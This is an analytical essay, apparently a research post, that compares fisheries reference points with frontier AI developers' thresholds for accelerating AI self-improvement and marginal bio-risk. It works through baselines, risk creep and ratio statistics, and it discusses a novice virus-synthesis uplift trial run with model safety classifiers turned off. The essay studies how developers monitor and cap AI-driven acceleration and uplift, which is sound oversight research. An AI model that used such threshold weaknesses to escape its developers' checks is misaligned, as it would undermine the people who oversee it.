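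The baseline here was the last model that the developer had fully evaluated. This is much better than a period of history, because the developer still has the model and can test it again. A false alarm also did little harm, since it led to an evaluation that someone might have wanted anyway.

The weak point was efficiency. The LessWrong post cites an Epoch estimate for the initial training stage, pre-training, which puts the time for efficiency to double at somewhere between 4.5 and 14.3 months, with 95% confidence. Over a year, that is an improvement of anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3 times. Suppose a developer trains a new model a year after the last evaluation, on twice the computing power. Its effective compute has grown

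2 × 1.8 = 3.6 times, or 2 × 6.3 = 12.6 times,

depending on which end of the range is right. A trigger set at four would not have fired in the first case, and in the second it would have fired months ago. Other methods widen the range further. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly later developers need less computing power to match an existing level of capability, and one of its checks gave an improvement of about 44 times a year.

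Anthropic had a similar difficulty. Its first policy required evaluations to leave enough margin that a model that passed could grow sixfold before becoming dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish this margin. It could not predict that far ahead with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

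Anthropic also used effective compute in a capability threshold. In March 2025 it split its existing thresholds for AI research into two levels, one of them for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Because effective compute grows by a multiple each year, doubling its pace means squaring that multiple. If it normally grows tenfold a year, two years of growth in one year is a hundredfold increase. If it actually grows fivefold, the increase is only twenty-fivefold, so a twofold error in the baseline becomes a fourfold error in the threshold. Anthropic's 2026 wording uses aggregate capabilities instead of effective compute. On an index that rises by a fixed number of points a year, doubling the pace means only doubling the number of points gained.

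### What supports a factor of two or five

Nobody has published much of a reason for either number. Anthropic's account of its policy changes explains what should double but not why doubling is the right amount, and OpenAI's definition includes an example but no derivation. Davidson's rough note, which puts the danger threshold at a multiple of three, shows how much reasonable guesses can differ.

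The 20% limit for fish is at least based on dozens of stocks that scientists watched decline. AI developers have no comparable record. There is only one frontier of AI progress, it has sped up noticeably perhaps once or twice, and nobody has yet lost control of it because it moved too fast. The near-doubling of 2024 shows that a factor of two is survivable when it comes from a new training method and involves 2024's models. It provides very little evidence about a doubling caused by much stronger models that also write the code for their successors.

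A developer could still derive a number from the argument about time. If a new generation normally takes G weeks, and the safety work on each one takes S weeks, then at k times the normal pace a generation takes G/k weeks. The safety work stops fitting when

k = G/S.

With OpenAI's implied G of 20 weeks, the threshold should be five if the safety work takes four weeks, two if it takes ten, and about 1.5 if it takes 13.

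The limited evidence favours the longer periods. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Six months would bring a year's worth of progress at twice the old pace, and two and a half years' worth at five times the pace. The interval between evaluations isn't the same as the time one evaluation takes, and teams can work on several models at once, so these figures can't determine the value of k. But they make k = 5 hard to justify as the point where concern should begin. It is easier to defend as the point where development must stop, which is how OpenAI uses it.

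The choice already has consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR puts Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.9, which is just short of one company's threshold and far from the other's.

### Can OpenAI's line be tested?

The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's lagging indicator is hardly falsifiable. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to match one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. The best-measured trend, pre-training efficiency, is known only to within a factor of about three (14.3 divided by 4.5). Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. On this view, a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error.

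The best reply is that the threshold's multiple of five is larger than the uncertainty in the baseline, which is a factor of about three. If efficiency used to double every 4.5 to 14.3 months, then at five times that pace it doubles every 0.9 to 2.9 months. Whichever baseline is right, a current doubling time of four months would fall short of the threshold and one of half a month would exceed it. The answer would depend on the baseline only for doubling times between 0.9 and 2.9 months. An unchanged pace could not be mistaken for a crossing, because the fastest past pace in the range is only about three times the slowest.

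On the same evidence, the criticism applies more strongly to a twofold threshold measured in this unit than to OpenAI's fivefold one. Twice the old pace means a doubling time between 2.3 and 7.2 months. This overlaps with the old range, which starts at 4.5 months. If efficiency had always doubled every six months, an analyst who believed the old figure was 14 months would wrongly conclude that the pace had more than doubled.

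This reply assumes that analysts know the current pace. If they know it no better than the old one, and they overestimate one and underestimate the other, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about ten. The reply also assumes that OpenAI has chosen efficiency as its unit, which it hasn't. The critics are right about the threshold as OpenAI wrote it, but OpenAI could repair it by naming a unit, publishing a value for 2024 and specifying the number of months.

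Such a threshold would need a carefully chosen unit of progress. In late 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger thezvi welcomes the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that perplexity captures only pre-training, and that scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into pieces. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from training after pre-training, including the step from o1 to o3 that OpenAI uses as its example of a generation. If progress were measured in perplexity, the 2024 baseline rate would be close to zero, and almost any improvement would count as more than five times as fast.

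The post's other complaints apply even if the measurement works. If progress runs at five times the old rate for six months, two and a half years' worth occurs before the rule is triggered (the post rounds this to three). OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them, although it must acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Outside bodies took part in the biological and cyber testing of GPT-5.5, but the post found none for self-improvement.

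The post instead proposes an absolute threshold. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, reaches two months. This avoids a historical baseline, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks people count. Naam compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply, at an 80% success rate, with records of real work inside OpenAI. The benchmark-based figure is 33 times his adjusted estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks.

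### OpenAI's measurements of research acceleration

OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up its research, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). In the November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

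The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. TechRadar reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may also reflect a change in the tasks people assigned. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI warns that staff may have delegated a different mix of tasks as the models got better.

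Use of agents has grown faster than their success. According to the Russian report, agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, an elevenfold rise. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

This evidence can't show that OpenAI's threshold has been crossed. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is some way off, since the agent fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. The lagging indicator is how quickly models improve. TechRadar notes that more activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress, and an elevenfold rise in agent hours could produce a large improvement or many discarded experiments.

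OpenAI came closer with a survey question that asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken at face value, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This is an opinion about staff productivity, which Anthropic ruled out as a reading of its own threshold. Staff also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although some pre-training specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

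The most relevant figure comes from OpenAI's own version of the ECI, on which its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Comparing that with the threshold requires a pace for 2024, but the pace changed during that year. Epoch AI gives 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024, and 6 for models without reasoning. If the pace rose by 90% in April 2024, it was about 7 points a year before then.

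| Possible baseline for 2024 | Points a year | Five times the baseline | Measured ratio at 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 70 | 1.2 |
| Frontier before April 2024 (implied) | about 7 | about 37 | 2.2 |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 30 | 2.7 |

OpenAI's own example leads to a similar result. Epoch scores o1 at 142.7 and o3, released 17 weeks later, at 147.1. A gain of 4.4 points every four weeks would be about 57 points a year, more than three times what OpenAI reports. Much of the 17-week interval also fell in 2025, outside the baseline year.

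OpenAI's version of the index may not match Epoch's exactly, but the two scales would have to differ by almost a factor of two for the ratio to reach the threshold, even with the lowest baseline. The choice of baseline changes the measured ratio more than twofold, but it doesn't change the conclusion because all the ratios are far below the threshold. If the threshold ratio were two, the ratios in the second and third rows would cross it, but the ratio in the first would not.

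## Baselines that move or come from the wrong years

The three candidate baselines for OpenAI's pace in 2024 ran from 6 to 14 points a year because they covered different months or different models. Measuring each one more precisely would not make them agree, because more data reduce only random error. If the true baseline is 10 points a year and the chosen years average 7, more data from those years only make the analysts more confident in 7.

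At least four faults behave like this:

- The baseline years were unusual, so their average is a poor guide to what is normal.
- The baseline period includes part of the change that the threshold is supposed to detect.
- The analysts have the wrong model of the past, such as the wrong catch history or a straight line through a curved trend.
- The baseline has moved since anyone estimated it, because the world has changed for other reasons.

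### Unusual years

Many fish surveys begin after fishing has started. Suppose a survey index has halved since its first year. Methot and colleagues explain that if the stock had barely been fished before the survey, it may now be near BMSY, the biomass that gives the largest sustainable catch. If it had been heavily fished, it may already have been at BMSY when the survey began, and the same halving would leave it near the level at which US law requires a rebuilding plan. Another 20 years of surveys would not show how heavily the stock was fished before the first one.

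Managers can work backwards from a survey index when they don't know a fish stock's unfished size, B0. If the stock was at a share d of B0 when the survey began, and the index has since fallen to a share q of its first value, the stock is now at d × q of B0. With a limit of 20% of B0 and an index that has halved, the stock is below the limit only if d was under 40%. Managers then only have to judge whether the stock could plausibly have been that depleted at the start, rather than estimate d exactly, and old catch records may be enough for that.

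Without such a check, the choice of starting point can determine the result. Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Proceedings of the Limit Reference Points and the Fish Stocks Provisions*, describe a Canadian government workshop where six groups worked on limits for a practice stock called Arctic sardine. One group used the average of an acoustic survey as a stand-in for BMSY, set the limit at 40% of it, and found the stock above the limit. Another thought the stock had probably collapsed before the survey began, so it used the survey average as one of its candidate limits and found the stock below it. Some of the difference arose because the first group included a second fishing area. A third group declined to set a limit.

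A slow start has a similar effect on a measure of AI progress. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's recent jump may partly reflect the company catching up after lagging behind. If so, its own early years are a low baseline.

### A baseline that contains the change

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update of its time horizons, shows how much the measured speed-up in AI progress depends on the years chosen. METR reports how long the 50% time horizon, its measure of task length, takes to double. A shorter doubling time means faster progress, so the speed-up is the baseline doubling time divided by the recent one. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or about 122 days.

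| Baseline years | Doubling time | Speed-up if the recent figure is 89 days | Speed-up if it is about four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 1.5 | 1.1 |

(METR's figure of 196 days for its full series would turn the 2.3 into 2.2.)

Only one of the four ratios passes a threshold of two. With a recent figure of 89 days, the pace has doubled only if the right baseline is longer than 178 days. One of the two baselines is longer than that and the other is shorter. Whether the pace has doubled therefore depends on whether 2019–2022 should count, and results from new models can't settle that.

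Both baselines also include 2024 and 2025, the years under test. Let the old pace be 1 and the new pace s, and let f be the fraction of the baseline period that comes after the change. The baseline then averages (1 − f) + fs, and the measured ratio is

R = s / (1 − f + fs).

However large s becomes, R can't exceed 1/f. Two of the three years in 2023–2025 are recent, so f is two-thirds and R can't exceed 1.5. Against that baseline, a threshold of two could never be reached, even if AI progress became a hundred times faster. For 2019–2025 the limit is 3.5. These limits are exact for simple averages but only approximate for METR's figures, which come from fitting trend lines to individual models. Even so, the 1.5 in the table is about as high as that comparison can go, so it is very weak evidence of how much progress sped up.

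The obvious remedy is to end the baseline before the change begins, but this can leave too little data. One doubling every 131 days gives about 8.4 doublings over 2023–2025, while one every 89 days gives 8.2 over 2024 and 2025 alone. Taken literally, these rates leave less than a fifth of a doubling for 2023, which would make later progress about 25 times as fast as progress that year. That ratio isn't credible, because its baseline is a single year and a handful of models.

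METR revised its estimates in March 2026, cutting the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the whole cut fell on the newest models, the 89 days would become about 93, and the ratio of 2.3 would become 2.2. Moving the start of the baseline from 2019 to 2023 has a much larger effect, and analysts make that choice before they look at any measurement error.

Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline has the same fault, to a lesser degree. If progress became 90% faster in April 2024, as Epoch AI's index suggests, nine of the baseline's 84 months fall in the faster period and raise its average by about 10%. Twice the baseline is then about 2.2 times the pace before April 2024.

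### A wrong model of the past

In another exercise at the Canadian workshop, the groups had two reconstructions of the sardine stock, because nobody knew how much foreign fleets had caught before the records began. One assumed a catch of 4,000 tonnes a year for that period, and the other assumed 80,000. Both reconstructions described the population acceptably. Further surveys would improve the estimate of today's stock but wouldn't show how much those fleets caught decades ago.

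Four of the six groups gave the two models equal weight and averaged them. Averaging at least reflects the uncertainty, but a speaker session at the same workshop included a warning that the best answer isn't necessarily in the middle. Here the foreign catch was probably either small or large, so an average may not match the actual catch history.

For AI, the uncertainty is in the shape of the trend. The METR ratios assume that progress ran at one steady rate and then switched to another. If the pace had instead risen smoothly by 15% a year all along, by mid-2026 it would be about double the average for 2018–2024. That would cross a twofold threshold even though nothing in particular had happened in 2026. Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the developer wanted to know. The pace would have doubled, leaving less time to test each model, but it would be a mistake to take the crossing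 as evidence that AI had begun to drive its own development.

Later models can help show which shape fits recent years, but the early part of the trend will always depend on the few models that existed in 2019.

### When the unfished stock changes

A fixed B0 assumes that the sea would support as many fish today as it did before fishing began. Warmer water, less food or more predators can make this false. Dynamic B0 replaces the fixed figure with an estimate of the stock that would exist today if nobody had ever fished it.

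Scientists calculate the unfished stock with the assessment model they already have. They first fit the model to the real catches and surveys to estimate how many young fish joined the stock each year and how fast fish grew and died. Then they run it again from the beginning with those estimates and no catches. A run of poor years for young fish lowers both the real stock and the unfished one, and the difference between them is the effect of fishing. Methot and colleagues caution that this assumes fishing did not itself alter the biology. If young fish were scarce because boats had caught their parents, scientists who reused the estimated numbers of young fish would wrongly attribute the scarcity to the environment.

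The two baselines can give opposite readings of the same stock, as in these invented cases with a limit of 20%.

| | Environment has worsened | Environment has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed B0 | 100,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| Dynamic B0 | 50,000 tonnes | 160,000 tonnes |
| Current stock | 18,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Share of fixed B0 | 18% (below the limit) | 30% (above) |
| Share of dynamic B0 | 36% (above) | 19% (below the limit) |

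The two readings fit together, because

current stock / fixed B0 = (current stock / dynamic B0) × (dynamic B0 / fixed B0).

In the worse environment, 18% is the product of 36%, which measures the effect of fishing, and 50%, which measures the effect of everything else. Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies*, use the logarithm of the 50% ratio to compare non-fishing effects across Australian stocks.

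Which reading should trigger action depends on what the limit protects. Dynamic B0 is the right baseline for deciding whether fishing caused the decline. But governments adopted the 20% limit largely because a depleted stock may stop replacing itself, and a stock with 18,000 tonnes of spawning fish faces the same risk even if the weather caused part of the decline. If the environmental change is permanent, however, a fixed B0 may set a recovery target the stock can't reach, and managers could keep the fishery closed for decades waiting for it.

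The choice of baseline also changes how hard people fish. In one of Penney and colleagues' illustrations, dynamic B0 is 75% of fixed B0, so a stock at 25% of fixed B0 is at 33% of dynamic B0. Suppose the permitted fishing rate rises in a straight line from zero at 20% of B0 to its full value at 35%. Boats may then fish at a third of the full rate under the fixed baseline and almost nine-tenths of it under the dynamic one. Switching to the dynamic baseline would therefore nearly triple the permitted rate, even though the environment has become worse.

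This is why most participants in the Canadian workshop rejected a fully dynamic B0 as the basis for a limit. They also disliked its volatility, since a few good or bad years for young fish would move the limit. One speaker advised against "ratcheting down" reference points as productivity falls, and another would change the fishing rate before changing the biomass limit. But others worried that Canada's policy required almost unattainable proof before anyone could move a limit. Newfoundland capelin, for example, had been collapsed for 30 years, and this still wasn't enough evidence that the change was irreversible.

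Simulations disagree on whether baselines should move with a stock's productivity. IPHC (2019), the commission that manages Pacific halibut, cites work by Berger in which dynamic B0 performed better when productivity had a clear trend. *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* (2023) found that adjusting targets when productivity falls can put more fishing pressure on a stressed stock than leaving the targets unchanged. But Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, found that for three stocks, rules that changed with productivity kept more fish in the water during bad periods and allowed larger catches in good ones.

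Collie and colleagues' conditions may explain part of the disagreement. A moving rule does well when the change in productivity is strong, lasts for decades, and managers learn of it quickly. A constant rule does better when the change is small compared with ordinary variation or the assessment arrives late. A change in how many fish the sea can support is also hard to detect from biomass records alone, according to *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment*, which recommends using other evidence, such as where the fish now live.

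Scientists sometimes move the baseline once instead of every year. Methot and colleagues report that, for tanner crab in the Bering Sea, scientists average recruitment only from 1982 onwards, because the regional climate shifted in 1976–77 and young crabs take five or six years to appear in the data. For jackass morwong off eastern Australia, Penney and colleagues compare the original B0 with a lower one from 1988. A single dated change is easier to check than a baseline that moves every year, but scientists have to justify the date. Methot and colleagues would presume that fishing caused a decline until there is good evidence for an environmental cause.

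Managers can use different baselines for different purposes. One rule that Penney and colleagues tested moves the target with dynamic B0 but keeps the limit at a share of fixed B0. This lets managers accept that a stock will never be as large as it once was without accepting a smaller safety margin.

### Shifting baselines

Daniel Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes another way a baseline can move. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with depleted stocks and treats those as normal.

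Suppose three generations each see a stock fall by 30%. Each reports a serious but bearable decline, and the stock ends at

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

of its original size. A fourth generation would take that 34% as its own 100%, and would reach a limit of 20% only when the stock was below 7% of what it had been.

Dynamic B0 and the baseline Pauly describes both fall over time, but dynamic B0 leaves out the effect of fishing. If boats remove half the fish and nothing else changes, dynamic B0 stays the same and the loss is visible. In Pauly's case, fishing lowers the baseline that people use to judge fishing. A useful test of any moving baseline is therefore whether the activity being controlled can move it.

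### Marginal risk in AI

AI developers use this sort of moving baseline when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with available tools. If a model helps a would-be attacker no more than a search engine does, it adds almost no risk.

Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this with a static historical standard, which a developer would set at one date, say 2023, and never adjust. A static standard is consistent, and outsiders can tell what it requires. But a developer bound by a 2023 standard could lose ground to competitors with weaker safeguards, and may abandon the standard if the rest of the industry hasn't adopted it. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline describes an attacker's current options less accurately over time.

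The Forum's members differed on which baseline to use when it surveyed them in June 2025. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon also compared a model with what was already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards were applied, but it could reconsider which safeguards it needed if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.

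The main objection to marginal risk is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Many models can each add a little, with none of them adding enough to cross a threshold. Suppose a novice with today's tools has a 2% chance of building a catastrophic weapon, and a developer must act if its model multiplies that chance by 1.5 or more. Nine models come out in turn, each raising the chance by a fifth over the one before. No developer ever has to act, and the novice's chance is now

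2% × 1.2⁹ = 10.3%,

which is past the 10% that Karnofsky suggested as a tripwire. A fixed 2% baseline with the same multiple of 1.5 would have required action at the third model. The Forum adds that one irresponsible release can move the baseline for everybody.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. The careful developer would lose users and influence, and the attacker would use the other model. This is a good argument about a single release, provided that the other model will remain available. Model weights that anyone can download will remain available, since nobody can recall the copies. But if a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it or improve its safeguards, so its availability today is a weaker reason for a competitor to relax its own precautions.

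The reply does not work for the whole series of releases. Each of the nine developers could have made it honestly, and each release then became part of what was "already available" for the next. By the fisheries test, marginal risk is more like Pauly's shifting baseline than dynamic B0, because the AI releases being controlled also help move the baseline.

An AI version of dynamic B0 would leave them out. Evaluators would ask what an attacker could do today with current laboratory equipment, published research and search engines, but no frontier model. That baseline would rise as the rest of the world changed, which addresses the complaint about a standard stuck in 2023, but new model releases would not raise it directly. It would be hard to estimate, since researchers increasingly use AI to produce the papers and tools that would count as non-AI resources. A control group that works without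 AI models, as in the novice experiment, would still give a usable approximation for some tasks.

Developers could also do as the Australian rule does, using marginal risk to decide on individual releases and a fixed baseline to cap the total. But no single developer controls the total. The Forum suggests that developers promise to keep safeguards at least as strict as the current norm, and share enough about those safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop one developer's safeguards from falling behind its competitors', but only a fixed standard that binds every developer could stop them all from loosening their safeguards together.

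## The statistics of a ratio with an estimated baseline

Even if analysts choose the right years and the right model of the past, they know the baseline only approximately, and usually the current level too. Unlike the faults described in the last section, this random error shrinks as data accumulate, and statisticians can estimate its size. A developer that measures a ratio of 1.9 against a threshold of 2 needs to know whether the typical error is nearer 0.05 or 0.5.

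### Combining the two errors

The usual measure of relative error is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is an estimate's standard error divided by the estimate. A baseline of 10 points a year with a standard error of 2 has a CV of 0.2. With X for the current level, B for the baseline and ρ for the correlation between their errors, the ratio R = X/B has

var(ln R) ≈ CV_X² + CV_B² − 2ρ·CV_X·CV_B.

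The formula comes from taking logarithms, since ln R = ln X − ln B. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and a small error in ln X is about the same as a small relative error in X. The square root of the result is roughly the relative error of the ratio. With both CVs at 0.2, it depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation of the errors (ρ) | Relative error of the ratio |
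|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |

If the two errors are independent, the ratio is less certain than either of its parts. If they have a common cause, some of the error cancels. Suppose an acoustic survey misses more fish than scientists assume, so their model underestimates every year's biomass by 20%. The estimates of the current stock and of B0, the unfished stock, are then both 20% too low, but their ratio is correct. Scientists can therefore know that a stock is at 30% of B0 without knowing its tonnage very well. The ratio is more certain than the current level when ρ, the correlation between the errors, exceeds CV_B/(2·CV_X), which is 0.5 when the CVs are equal.

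Even perfect correlation only reduces the ratio's error to the difference between the two CVs. Across the four orange roughy runs of 2025, the standard deviation on a log scale was roughly 43% for current biomass, 11% for B0 and 36% for the share of B0. Some of the error cancelled, but B0 had so little error that it could not offset much of the error in current biomass. (Four runs are a small sample, so these percentages are rough.)

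Measures of AI progress may have the opposite problem. If the last model in the baseline period gets a high score by luck, the old pace looks faster than it was, and the new pace looks slower because it is measured from that score. The errors have opposite signs, so dividing one pace by the other compounds them.

### Why the ratio is too high on average

Suppose the current pace is 20 and the true baseline is 10, but analysts are equally likely to estimate the baseline at 8 or at 12. They will calculate a ratio of either 2.5 or 1.67. These average 2.08, although the true ratio is 2 and the baseline estimates average 10. The average is too high because, as in the first section, an underestimate moves the ratio further than an equal overestimate.

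For small errors, the average ratio exceeds the true one by a factor of about

1 + CV_B² − ρ·CV_X·CV_B.

With independent errors, this is 4% for a baseline CV of 0.2 and 25% for a CV of 0.5. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, points out that if the baseline estimate is normally distributed, the ratio strictly has no average, because some estimates would be arbitrarily close to zero. The formula is a usable approximation when estimates near zero are extremely unlikely.

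Hart's *Quantifying the tradeoff between precaution and yield in fishery reference points* gives an example from sea scallops. When a scallop dies naturally, its two shells stay hinged together for a while. Scientists estimate natural mortality by dividing the number of hinged empty shells by the number of live scallops, and then by the time a hinge takes to come apart. Hart put that time at 33 weeks, with a standard deviation of 12. Because this uncertain time is in the denominator, the simulated mortality rates had a median of about 0.12 a year but a mean of about 0.15.

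This bias doesn't make any single estimate more likely to be too high than too low, and in the first example the two errors were equally likely. The bias matters when analysts average several ratios. Franz simulated that procedure and found that the result was biased and could be much more variable than dividing one average by another. Its confidence limits became less accurate in larger samples, because larger samples reduced the random error but not the bias. It is better to average the baseline estimates first and divide once, which gives the correct ratio of 2 in the example above. Averaging the ratios would lead to false alarms for AI and misses for fish.

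### Fieller's interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest interval for a ratio is the measured ratio plus or minus about two standard errors. This works poorly when the baseline is uncertain, and the classic alternative is a method that Fieller published in 1940.

Fieller's method avoids division. If r were the true ratio, then X − rB would be zero apart from error. The analyst tries every possible r and keeps those for which

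|X − rB| ≤ t·√(s_X² − 2r·s_XB + r²·s_B²),

where s_X and s_B are the standard errors, s_XB is the covariance of the two errors, and t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The values that pass form the interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in r, and its solutions are the ends of the interval.

In every row below, the current pace is 20 with a standard error of 2, and the baseline is estimated at 10 with an independent error. The measured ratio is therefore always 2.

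| Standard error of the baseline | Fieller's 95% interval | Simple symmetric interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 to 3.38 | 1.12 to 2.88 |
| 4 | 1.07 to 9.3 | 0.38 to 3.62 |
| 5 | 0.97 to 100 | 0.00 to 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.89 upwards, with no upper end | −0.38 to 4.38 |

In the last row, the baseline's 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22. This includes zero, and dividing by a number close enough to zero gives an arbitrarily large ratio. Fieller's method also includes ratios below −11, which would require a negative baseline. Its interval is bounded on both sides only if the baseline differs significantly from zero, which at 95% confidence means a CV below about 0.51. If the current level also does not differ significantly from zero, the method may not exclude any ratio.

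The interval in the last row has no upper limit, but it excludes ratios below 0.89, so the pace has probably not fallen much. A developer with this baseline still could not show that it had stayed below its threshold, however high that threshold was.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits, as the symmetric one does, can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Franz adds that Fieller's method has the same problem if researchers report only the ratios with finite intervals. A developer would be making this mistake if it published its acceleration ratio only when the interval was finite.

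Accepting a lower confidence level is more honest. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) describes finite intervals guaranteed only up to a confidence level that depends on the data. In the last row of the table, Fieller's interval at 80% confidence would run from 1.1 to 8.7.

Franz finds that simpler methods are adequate for 95% limits if the baseline's CV is below about one-third. Working in logarithms improves the variance formula's interval. With a standard error of 2, it runs from 1.29 to 3.10, which is closer to Fieller's interval than the symmetric one is. B0 will usually meet Franz's condition where catch records are long, but a pace of progress measured over only one or two years may not.

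### A trial with five successes in the control group

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless version of the novice experiment described in the first section. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. The researchers blocked language models for the control group and gave the other group the leading models of summer 2025, with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

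Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The control group's success rate is the baseline, so the measured ratio is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

For a proportion based on c successes among n people, CV² is 1/c − 1/n. The two groups contain different people, so ρ is zero, and

var(ln R) ≈ (1/4 − 1/77) + (1/5 − 1/76) = 0.42.

The square root is 0.65, and the 95% interval is 0.79 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues report 0.24 to 2.62, using Koopman's method for ratios of proportions. Fieller's formula gives a much wider interval, 0.04 to 5.6, because the baseline's CV of 0.43 is close to the cutoff of 0.51. With three control successes instead of five, Fieller's interval would have no upper limit. Koopman's interval is better here because Fieller's method assumes a normal distribution,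 which fits a count of five successes poorly.

All three intervals include both a halving and a doubling of the success rate. If a developer had promised to act when its models doubled novices' success rate, it could not have determined from this comparison whether to act. One person's result also makes a large difference to the ratio, which would have been 0.99 with four control successes instead of five.

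The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group to finish, which would have given a CV of about 0.24 in a group this size. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12%. The actual rate was 6.6%, at which the control group would have needed about 128 people to bring the CV down to Franz's one-third, and about 355 to bring it down to 0.2. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Low baselines are common for dangerous capabilities, since few novices can do the dangerous thing unaided, and testing a relative threshold against a low baseline takes a large trial.

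### Bayesian estimates and the prior

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to data from the same trial and estimated the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32. This estimate is above 1, unlike the earlier one of 0.79.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with the data. A computer then draws thousands of sets of plausible values from the updated distribution, called the posterior. Each set includes a current level and a baseline, and dividing the first by the second gives a plausible ratio. The share of these ratios above k is the probability that the threshold has been crossed, which is the kind of figure New Zealand's 50% rule requires. The draws already account for any correlation between the errors in the current level and the baseline.

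The trial's model used information from all five laboratory tasks. It assumed that the effects of language models on different tasks resemble one another, and so moved each task's estimate towards the average. People with language models did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the control group. This pulled the estimate for the core sequence above 1. Its 95% interval was 0.69 to 2.35, about half as wide as Koopman's on a log scale, and the probability of any benefit was 78%. For a typical task of this kind, the model's estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The matching 2.62 in Koopman's interval is a coincidence.)

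The Bayesian estimate lies well inside Koopman's interval, so the two results don't conflict. Its extra precision depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on another. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled results. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit, but the researchers say it may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate.

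They chose weak priors, which rule out little beyond absurd values. A stronger prior can determine the answer when data are scarce. Suppose the current pace is 18 points a year, with a relative error of 10%, and the baseline data give an estimate of 8. Suppose also that, before seeing those data, an analyst expected a baseline of 12, give or take 30%.

| Error in the baseline data | Prior | Baseline after combining | Ratio | Chance that it exceeds 2 |
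|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 8.0 | 2.25 | 65% |
| 30% | 12, give or take 30% | 9.8 | 1.84 | 36% |
| 10% | None | 8.0 | 2.25 | 80% |
| 10% | 12, give or take 30% | 8.3 | 2.16 | 71% |

The choice of prior moves the probability from one side of 50% to the other when the data are poor, and matters much less when they are good. A developer that will use a Bayesian estimate should therefore publish its prior along with the threshold, before it knows which prior would favor it.

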